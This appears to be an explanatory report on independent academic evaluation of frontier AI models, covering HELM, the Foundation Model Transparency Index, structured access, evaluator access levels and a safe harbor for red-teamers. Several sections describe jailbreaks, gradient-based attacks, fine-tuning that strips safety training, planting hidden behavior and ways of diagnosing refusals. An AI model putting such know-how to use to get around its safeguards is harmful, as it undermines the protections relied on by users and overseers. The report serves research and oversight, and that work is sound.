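# Academics as independent evaluators of frontier AI models and their demand for research access

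## Stanford's tests of models and ratings of companies

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at large scale, which people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, summarizing documents or writing code. The most capable ones are called frontier models, and only a handful of companies build them. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and hold what it has learned. Some companies publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, look inside it and change it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its output.

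The difference matters a lot to researchers. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. When a model is available only through an API, the company sets the price and the rules of use, and it can change the model, retire it or close a researcher's account.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and where it fails. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. An evaluation is independent when the testers choose their own methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer.

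Money is one reason universities took up this work. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the most capable systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A university cannot spend that on one model, but it can afford to test models that others built.

### HELM

The best-known academic evaluation of language models is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), directed by the computer scientist Percy Liang, released it in November 2022. At the time, nobody could properly compare language models because developers chose their own test datasets. *Language Models are Changing AI*, by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, counted 405 datasets across the major papers on language models. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common,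 and several companies had published essentially no results.

HELM puts every model through the same tests. Its basic unit is the scenario, which consists of a task, a domain (what kind of text, who wrote it and when) and a language. The team chose 16 core scenarios and took seven measurements on them:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, for instance to typing errors;
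- fairness, for instance when the dialect changes;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

Another 26 narrower scenarios test individual skills and risks, such as reasoning or writing disinformation. Each model gets the same plain style of prompt, with a few worked examples before the real question, so that a high score does not simply reflect clever prompt writing. The HELM website also publishes the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check the scores against what the model wrote.

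The first round covered 30 models from 12 providers. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, or fewer than three of the 16. HELM raised that to 96.0%. The work took a team of 50 people about a year and involved more than 4,900 evaluations and 17 million calls to models. Running the commercial models cost $38,000 at the time, and running the open ones took almost 20,000 GPU hours.

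In HELM's news summarization test, human judgments contradicted the automatic scores. The model reads a few articles with their summaries and then summarizes a new article. A program scores the result with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the summary shares with a reference summary from the dataset. Models that developers had specially trained on these datasets appeared to do well on such automatic measures. But when the HELM team had people judge the summaries, they rated general models that had seen only a few examples above the specially trained ones, and they rated the reference summaries below the models' summaries. ROUGE-L had therefore been measuring similarity to a poor standard. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the field badly needed better datasets for summarization.

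They also found that the form of the prompt had a large effect on performance and that the best form varied with the model and the scenario. Giving every model the same prompt makes the results easier to compare, but some models may therefore score well below their best.

Stanford could not have run these tests without help from the companies it was testing. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs gave it free credits for their models, and Anthropic and Microsoft gave it API access to models that were otherwise closed. Google helped to pay for the project, but Stanford had no access to Google's PaLM or to Chinchilla, from Google's sister company DeepMind, so both are missing from the results. A company could therefore keep a closed model out of the public ranking by not giving Stanford access.

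This kind of access also makes it hard to determine why a model scored as it did. HELM found that instruction tuning, further training with human feedback, let an Anthropic model of about 50 billion parameters compete with a Microsoft and NVIDIA model ten times the size. This was one of its main findings, but HELM could not explain the advantage because the companies' tuning methods were not public. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may partly reflect memorization. Nor can they examine a model's internals through an API.

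Newer models have made it harder to test every model the same way, because many of them work through a problem at length before they answer. Stanford CRFM's leaderboard *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) switched off this "thinking" where possible and left out the models where it was not. This keeps the comparison even, but it means testing some models without one of their main strengths and others not at all.

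HELM is no longer a current guide to frontier models. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards take no new evaluations. Outsiders may still add notable models to the code and run the tests themselves, though according to the policy, tests may break as companies change their APIs or withdraw old models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

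Some questions about a model have no answer in its outputs: what data went into it, how much computing power, who tested it before release. In October 2023 members of the HELM team, with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, began to grade companies on whether they answer such questions in public. Rishi Bommasani, who led both projects, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that foundation model companies were becoming less transparent. (HAI is the Stanford institute that houses CRFM.)

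The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the first edition, 32 concerned the making of the model (data, labor, computing), 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions and discussed the rest. The companies could then object, and eight of the ten did. Points reward only disclosure, so a company earns one for publishing its data workers' wages, however low they are. The scoring was also lenient, as Bommasani and colleagues write that they usually rounded a half-point up.

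For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports on themselves. For the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote most of the indicators as well.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the reports | Indicators | Mean | Range |
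|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | Original 100 | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Same 100 | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 | 14–95 |

The paper's abstract lists the last mean as 40, while the website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists it as 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the result, and Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), repeated that transparency had declined after a better year.

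A good part of the 17-point fall comes from the choice of companies. In 2024 the index covered only companies that had agreed to take part. In 2025 the team also graded six that had not submitted reports, and these averaged 25. The seven that did submit averaged 54, compared with 58 for the 2024 volunteers. Among the nine companies in both editions, the mean fell six points, from about 55 to about 49.

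That smaller figure includes two companies whose scores rose, IBM by 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, by 16. The other seven all fell, by almost 15 points on average. Meta lost 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

Stricter indicators account for some of those losses. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as empty as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities for which it had specifically optimized the model. Method matters too, since Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, and a company that writes its own report can put in things no search would find. (The rise of 2024 owed a lot to the same effect: companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average during the process.)

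But changes in method don't explain every loss. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Mistral went from being graded on an open-weight model to being graded on a closed one. So transparency did decline at several important companies, though by less than the headline figure suggests. Measuring the decline would require grading the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules.

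The share of contacted companies that submitted reports to the team fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Anthropic did not write a report either, though its staff discussed its scores extensively with the team.

Several of the 2025 indicators bear directly on outside testing, and here the results are thin. Of the 13 companies:

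- five (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they give outside researchers API credits;
- two (Amazon and IBM) disclosed whether they grant anyone specialized access, and to roughly how many people;
- five (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they contract to evaluate risks;
- two (AI21 Labs and IBM) published the code and prompts that would let someone repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests;
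- none disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

A company that misses a point has not disclosed enough about researchers' access, but it may still give them access. The last result is the most damaging for anyone who relies on published scores, because it is still as unclear as it was in 2022 whether a model has already seen HELM's questions.

### The critique from open-model researchers

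Within days of the first edition, four researchers from the open-model community published a long attack on it, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. It appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and in the newsletter of its first author, Lambert (2023). They mainly argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency. Researchers usually call a model transparent when they can get the model, the data and the evaluation procedure. By the critics' count, releasing weights and data was worth three points in a hundred. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it was built, and the critics argued that it deserved zero from a research point of view.

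Their test case was BLOOMZ, a model from BigScience, an open research collaboration that had made a principle of documenting its work. The index docked it for failing to report the market sectors its users worked in and its policies on user data, although nobody was running it as a service and there was no such data to collect. The critics also found points withheld for facts that stood in the BLOOMZ paper. Their own count gave the model 85. They had an interest in the matter, since all of them had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had, and they said so. (Two of the index's authors had contributed to the original BLOOM model as well.)

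The index team replied in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes in part. The team wrote that open weights help a developer on six indicators, and that a developer can earn the points on user data by stating that it neither stores nor sells any. The critics corrected their text, which had overlooked the point for full access to a model, but maintained their argument, noting that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points with closed weights.

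They also predicted that the score would become a target and that companies with staff to spare would win by producing paperwork. Later editions only partly support this. IBM scored 95 in 2025 with answers that, according to Wan and colleagues, nearly all mirror the format of the examples the team had supplied. But the answers also have content. For example, IBM put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million and broke the sum down, which almost no other company did. Two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third with 72 and 66, ahead of much richer companies such as Google, with 41, and Meta, with 31.

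The 2025 rules seem to reflect some of the criticism. Critics had objected that a developer who rents computing power may be unable to find out how much energy the training used. Such a developer can now earn the point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier it relies on for that information. To claim that an evaluation is reproducible, a company must now publish the code and the prompts. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of three outside researchers who reviewed the new indicators. Open weights still have only one indicator of their own.

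### Liang's case for openness, and his ties

Liang argued for academic testing in the HELM announcement, which he wrote with Bommasani and Tony Lee. They argued that whoever designs the tests has power over the field, because "benchmarks set the agenda and orient progress", and that this power should not belong only to the institutions that build the models. Because testing depends on access, they wrote, "we need to develop the community norms that provide researchers with adequate access". Liang had proposed a review board for this purpose earlier in 2022, and he later backed the 2024 open letter on protection for researchers.

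More recently, Liang has moved from testing other people's models to building some in public. Marin, which he and colleagues launched in 2025, develops language models and publishes the code, training data and experiment records, including those of failed runs. Outsiders can check the training data for overlap with tests instead of asking a company about it. But Marin opens up only its own models, so researchers can only draw inferences from them about closed frontier models.

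Academics have business ties too. In July 2022 Liang co-founded Together AI, which supplies computing power for open models. Four months later the HELM team used Together's machines to run all the open models it tested. The team thanked the company in its announcement but did not mention Liang's connection to it. Liang was also a consultant to Microsoft from 2018 until May 2023, and HELM tested a Microsoft model during that time. There is no sign that either tie influenced the results, and one main finding, that open models lagged behind closed ones, did not favor Together.

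The papers on the index disclose more, listing each author's connections. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October 2025, while the paper was still being prepared. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which received the highest score in the index's history. The authors say that the partnerships had no effect on the scoring. The team publishes the companies' reports with the scores, so anyone can check IBM's 95 points as the critics checked the score for BLOOMZ.

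## Structured access and how much evaluators need to see

The HELM team accessed closed models through APIs. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this kind of arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). His argument is mostly about preventing misuse, but he also proposes a way for outsiders to study models that their developers will not publish.

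### Lending the tool and keeping the file

AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and papers they should publish. Shevlane thought this debate was too narrow. A trained model is information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool for tasks such as writing an essay or sorting social media posts by political leaning. Developers who treat a model only as information can only decide how much of it to release.

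Selective release works for plain facts, because a hospital can share some records and keep others private. It works badly for know-how with both good and harmful uses, because "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses only. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. Its makers published the model but left out the code that produces the text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Developers also can't take information back once it is out, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

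Shevlane concluded that developers should let people use a model without giving them its weights, which requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Developers can build them into the model through training or apply them as procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building a copy. Both sets are necessary because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety features through further training.

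Shevlane's main example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI generally allowed harmless uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could monitor what customers sent, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. A cap on queries could also make it harder to train a copy on GPT-3's answers. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

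Shevlane also suggested ways to restore some of what researchers lose when they can't download a model. A researcher could write a program that analyzes the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the argument, adds special logins for researchers and saved copies of the model from earlier stages of training. He thought academics should leave building ever larger models to industry and concentrate on understanding them.

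Running such a service is expensive for small developers, including university labs. Shevlane therefore proposed a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. One organization would host many developers' models, and its experts would decide who may do what with each. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, published by the research institute GovAI, proposes a public-sector version in which a US government program that supplies academics with computing power would host large models behind an API.

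### The objection about power

Shevlane himself raised the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers. They have products to sell, and they may not have to account to anyone for their decisions about access.

He replied in part that governments or independent bodies could regulate these decisions, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. He also argued that publishing a model spreads less power than people assume, borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it, and common rules become harder to set. Wide availability may not help the weak either. Handcuffs are mainly useful to the police, however many people can buy them, and an employee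 can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

This is a good answer to people who expect open release to make society more equal, but it doesn't help an evaluator much, because an evaluator isn't seeking power over other users. A researcher who wants to test a company's model needs the freedom to use it without asking, and structured access takes that away. Several of the controls that Shevlane counts as advantages also become problems when the developer is being tested, because the company can see which tests a researcher runs and can stop them. Regulation could meet the objection, but only if someone other than the developer decides on access and can enforce the decision. Shevlane offered that as a possibility, and structured access can exist without it.

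### Who should decide

Two proposals tried to take at least part of the decision away from the developer. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, described a Foundation Models Review Board, which would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the type of access needed and a plan for handling risks.
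3. At least three board members review it, and the developer is one of them.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer takes the final decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer provides the access.

The developer may overrule the board, but the wider community would learn of it. Liang and colleagues wanted developers on the board because it might achieve little without them, but accepted that the public would not trust a board that developers dominated.

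To find out what researchers lacked, Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied a model that the researchers or their organization had built, compared with one of the 18 by academics. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly in universities, said that access could decide whether they took on a project.

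Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with more functions than the commercial one. Researchers would learn which model they were using and how its developer had trained it. They could see the probabilities behind its output, train it further, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using old versions after new ones came out. Bucknall and Trager left out any way to view or change a model's internals because they considered the internals too sensitive and the methods for studying them too immature. They suggested that a board "independent of the firm's own research activities" could decide on each project, and that a separate organization might one day act as an intermediary between developers and researchers, as Liang's board would.

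Bucknall and Trager's board is stronger on paper than Liang's because it would make decisions rather than only give advice. But it might not be independent of the company, even if it were independent of the company's researchers, and Bucknall and Trager do not settle who would appoint it. Under Liang's plan, a company would at least have to overrule the board publicly, but it would also see every plan to test its product before the testing began. Neither board could force a company to take part. In 2024, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* was still recommending that somebody create an "independently mediated" program.

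### From black box to white box

How much access researchers should ask for depends on what they want to show. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

- **Black-box:** testers send inputs and read outputs.
- **Grey-box:** they also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
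- **White-box:** they have the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, which show how small changes to its numbers would affect a result. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further.
- **De facto white-box:** they can run any white-box analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.
- **Outside-the-box:** they get information about how the company made and deployed the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

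Outside-the-box access is separate from the rest, because someone who holds all the weights still can't read the training data.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out, since nobody can try every input. White-box methods make the search for faults more powerful. Testers can use gradients to find inputs that break the model, and researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models before trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training and uncover abilities that the training had only suppressed.

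A model's internals can sometimes also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples. But if a program that reads the model's activations can't detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's stated politics.

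*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit requires, but defends it because testers can repeat queries easily, the security risks are lower, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. Methods for interpreting a model's internals were also immature. One of the researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 was "fairly confident" that no such method could yet support firm claims about safety. Casper and colleagues are therefore most convincing on attacks and fine-tuning, which already worked. Black-box tests can show how a product responds to the inputs tried, but evaluators need more access to find out what somebody could make the model do.

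### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. To define it, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information and time.

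| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; versions from earlier in training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | The company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt); how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
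| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool settings and the detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus all activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, and the filters themselves | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

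Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than ordinary customers get. Charnock and colleagues regard it as the minimum under the code and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. They note that companies had already provided several elements of AL2 at various times, and they think existing safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk. They describe AL3 as experimental, since as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box methods on a closed model. The access evaluators got in practice also fell short of AL1. For example, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

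The labels are not yet standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but moves the model's raw reasoning and the system prompt up to AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" therefore still has to list what that included. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit justifies, and describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

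### Finding out what caused a refusal

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to make a virus more contagious and gets a refusal. The model may have declined because of its training or its system prompt. A separate filter may have blocked the request or the answer, or the interface may have stopped the request before it reached the model. The model may also not know the answer. The cause matters because a filter gives no protection once somebody has stolen the weights, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge is much less useful to a thief.

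With ordinary black-box access, the evaluator may see the same words whatever caused a refusal. Rephrasing the question or comparing the API with the company's chat product can give hints about the cause. If only the product refuses, the cause is probably something the company has built around the model, such as a filter. But this is guesswork, because the evaluator can't test the filter separately.

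At AL1 the evaluator can switch off the filters and ask again. If the model now answers, the filters were blocking the answer. If it still refuses, the evaluator can check whether the company's system prompt told it to. The model's written reasoning may also help, though Casper and colleagues caution that the reasons models give for their decisions are often not the real ones. The evaluator can then try the version without refusal training. If that version answers well, the released model probably has the knowledge too but has been trained to refuse. A bad answer suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, although a better prompt might still succeed.

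At AL2, the evaluator can see directly how the filters respond to the request and to the answer. Next-word probabilities show whether the refusal was almost certain or a close call, and fine-tuning shows how easily someone could remove it. At AL3, the evaluator can run the filters alone on thousands of requests to find gaps, and search the model's activations for signs of knowledge that its answers do not reveal.

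Evaluators can still struggle to identify a block at the interface, because none of the three levels explicitly includes the company's server logs. They may have to ask an engineer, and Casper and colleagues count such help from staff as a form of outside-the-box access.

### The security case for restricting access

Companies have serious reasons to limit what outsiders see. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

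Hurel and colleagues cite that leak in their report, which the British defense think tank RUSI published with support from Google. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, because an attacker could plant hidden behavior or remove safety training. They rate queries among the least risky, though a competitor can still train an imitation on the answers. Between these extremes, next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with extensive access to activations could approximately work out the weights.

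The LLaMA leak is an argument against handing out copies, which most of the proposals for deeper access avoid. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Alternatively, they develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, and then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in this way.
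- **Legal:** auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Hurel and colleagues add credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and secure enclaves (protected areas of hardware for sensitive computations). However, session logs also let the company watch the evaluator at work, which reduces the evaluator's independence.

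The technical safeguards are the least ready. In 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that how to design a flexible and secure enough interface was an open research problem, and in 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that privacy-preserving tools such as enclaves probably had to become more efficient before evaluators could rely on them at scale. A simple rule for separating safe requests from unsafe ones is also hard to write. A small sample of the weights is probably harmless, but certain calculations that combine weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which companies can object to individual requests and somebody rules on the objections.

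Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have other reasons to refuse. A deep audit could expose weak performance or careless risk management, harming a company's reputation and perhaps making it legally liable. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI law, Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Companies already use confidentiality agreements to limit that risk, but they may not be able to enforce such agreements as firmly against visiting auditors without a law behind them.

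## The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor for researchers

Most academics have no special arrangement with a developer. They test a model after its release through an ordinary customer account and have to accept the customer terms, including a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. The company can enforce the policy by closing accounts or going to court.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors, including Kapoor, Liang and Bommasani, argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these policies were holding back useful research. They pointed out that usage policies typically forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards or to make it produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Researchers have to try these things to test whether the safeguards work. Companies said they welcomed outside testing but rarely said when they allowed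 it. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask whether its policy had exemptions for research and got no reply.

### Closed accounts

Their one detailed example is Midjourney, which sells an image generator. In January 2024 the writer Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning that it produced close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a threat of legal action or a permanent ban to its terms, for users who try to infringe intellectual property. The terms already warned users whose infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". (Southen is one of the 23 authors of the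 safe harbor paper.)

Longpre and colleagues knew of other suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld the details to protect the researchers. They also compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons when it blocks something | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
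| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress testing, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

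The entry for Google is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper Longpre and colleagues credit the company with a safe harbor for security research. Midjourney's row is odd because the company was one of only three with an appeals process, yet it had suspended more researchers than any other company they knew of, so having a way to appeal evidently doesn't guarantee much.

The evidence that these policies deter research in general is thin. It rests partly on informal discussions among Longpre, the other co-authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder tests, working on text rather than more provocative images, or sharing findings only with close contacts. The co-authors acknowledge that everyone in these discussions had gone ahead with safety research, so the paper can't show how many people gave up or never started. They also report that OpenAI's enforcement was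 often lax.

### A promise not to sue

The first half of the proposal is a legal safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set disclosure rules. It deals mainly with two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits against anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows civil suits against anyone who bypasses technical controls on access to a copyrighted work. A company might argue that using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, violates one or both laws.

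Under the wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and make no claim under the DMCA. It would also waive any of its own terms that forbid the research, and if somebody else sued, it would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security holes. In return, researchers would have to:

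- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid harming users, disrupting the service or destroying data;
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it and delete their copies.

Meta and Anthropic already protected security researchers, but they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The promise gives critics little protection if the company they criticize can decide afterward that it doesn't apply. Without that discretion, a researcher who had followed the rules could argue that in court.

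A company can only give up its own claims, though. It can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges, and some violations of both laws are crimes. In some jurisdictions it can also be a crime to make a model generate certain images, even for a safety test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own, which may require legislation. The US Department of Justice set a precedent in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research.

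### A promise not to close the account

The second half of the proposal is a technical safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from account suspension. It is needed because a promise not to sue would not have kept Southen's accounts open. A technical safe harbor is harder to design, because a company that detects an attempted jailbreak can't easily tell why the person is attempting it. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions.

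One option is to let trusted outside bodies, such as universities or nonprofits, approve researchers in advance. Each body would get API keys from the company, give them to researchers it had vetted, and take responsibility for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing and models with academics, could help choose these bodies. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that the scheme would fail if companies accepted only a few partners or shut out the more critical ones.

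The other is an appeals process, which works as follows:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the violations match the plan, and that nothing suggests a breach of the disclosure rules.
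4. A researcher who still loses the account can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This would help a university lab much more than it would have helped Southen, whom the paper lists without an institution. As with Liang's review board, the company would learn in advance what a researcher plans to test. Neither safe harbor addresses a fear that Longpre mentioned in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers who upset a company may hurt their chances of getting a job there.

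### Would misusers pose as researchers?

Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, judged afterward, so someone who wanted a model's help with a crime could not qualify just by claiming to do research. Anyone who broke the law, published a dangerous flaw without warning the company, or never reported it would have no defense. Longpre and colleagues also argue that the existing terms mainly deter honest people, so attackers may keep exploiting flaws that researchers are afraid to look for.

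This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because lawsuits come after the event anyway and a company loses nothing by waiting to see how someone behaved. It is less convincing for accounts. If a company leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a weapon, a later finding of bad faith won't get the instructions back. Longpre and colleagues seem to accept this, since both of their solutions involve some vetting or registration before the tests begin. The technical safe harbor therefore in effect protects researchers who have identified themselves, and its value depends on who checks them. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study.

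### The copyright exemption request

Longpre and colleagues released their paper with an open letter to AI companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the paper in January 2024 by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but it did not make clear what these terms covered.

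Some of the co-authors also tried to change the law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI. Supporters including HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting flaws) for other companies, asked the Office to widen the exemption to research on harmful outputs in general. A group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre backed that request, and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

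The Office refused in October 2024. Its reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were partly good news for researchers, because it concluded that section 1201 probably doesn't forbid what they do:

- **New accounts:** Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even when the person has no permission.
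- **Rate limits:** A cap on how often a user may send prompts doesn't control access to a work. Researchers who slow down to stay under it are complying with it.
- **Safeguards:** An almost endless variety of prompts gets past a model's filters in normal use, so the filters don't effectively control access either. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt that the system handles like any other.

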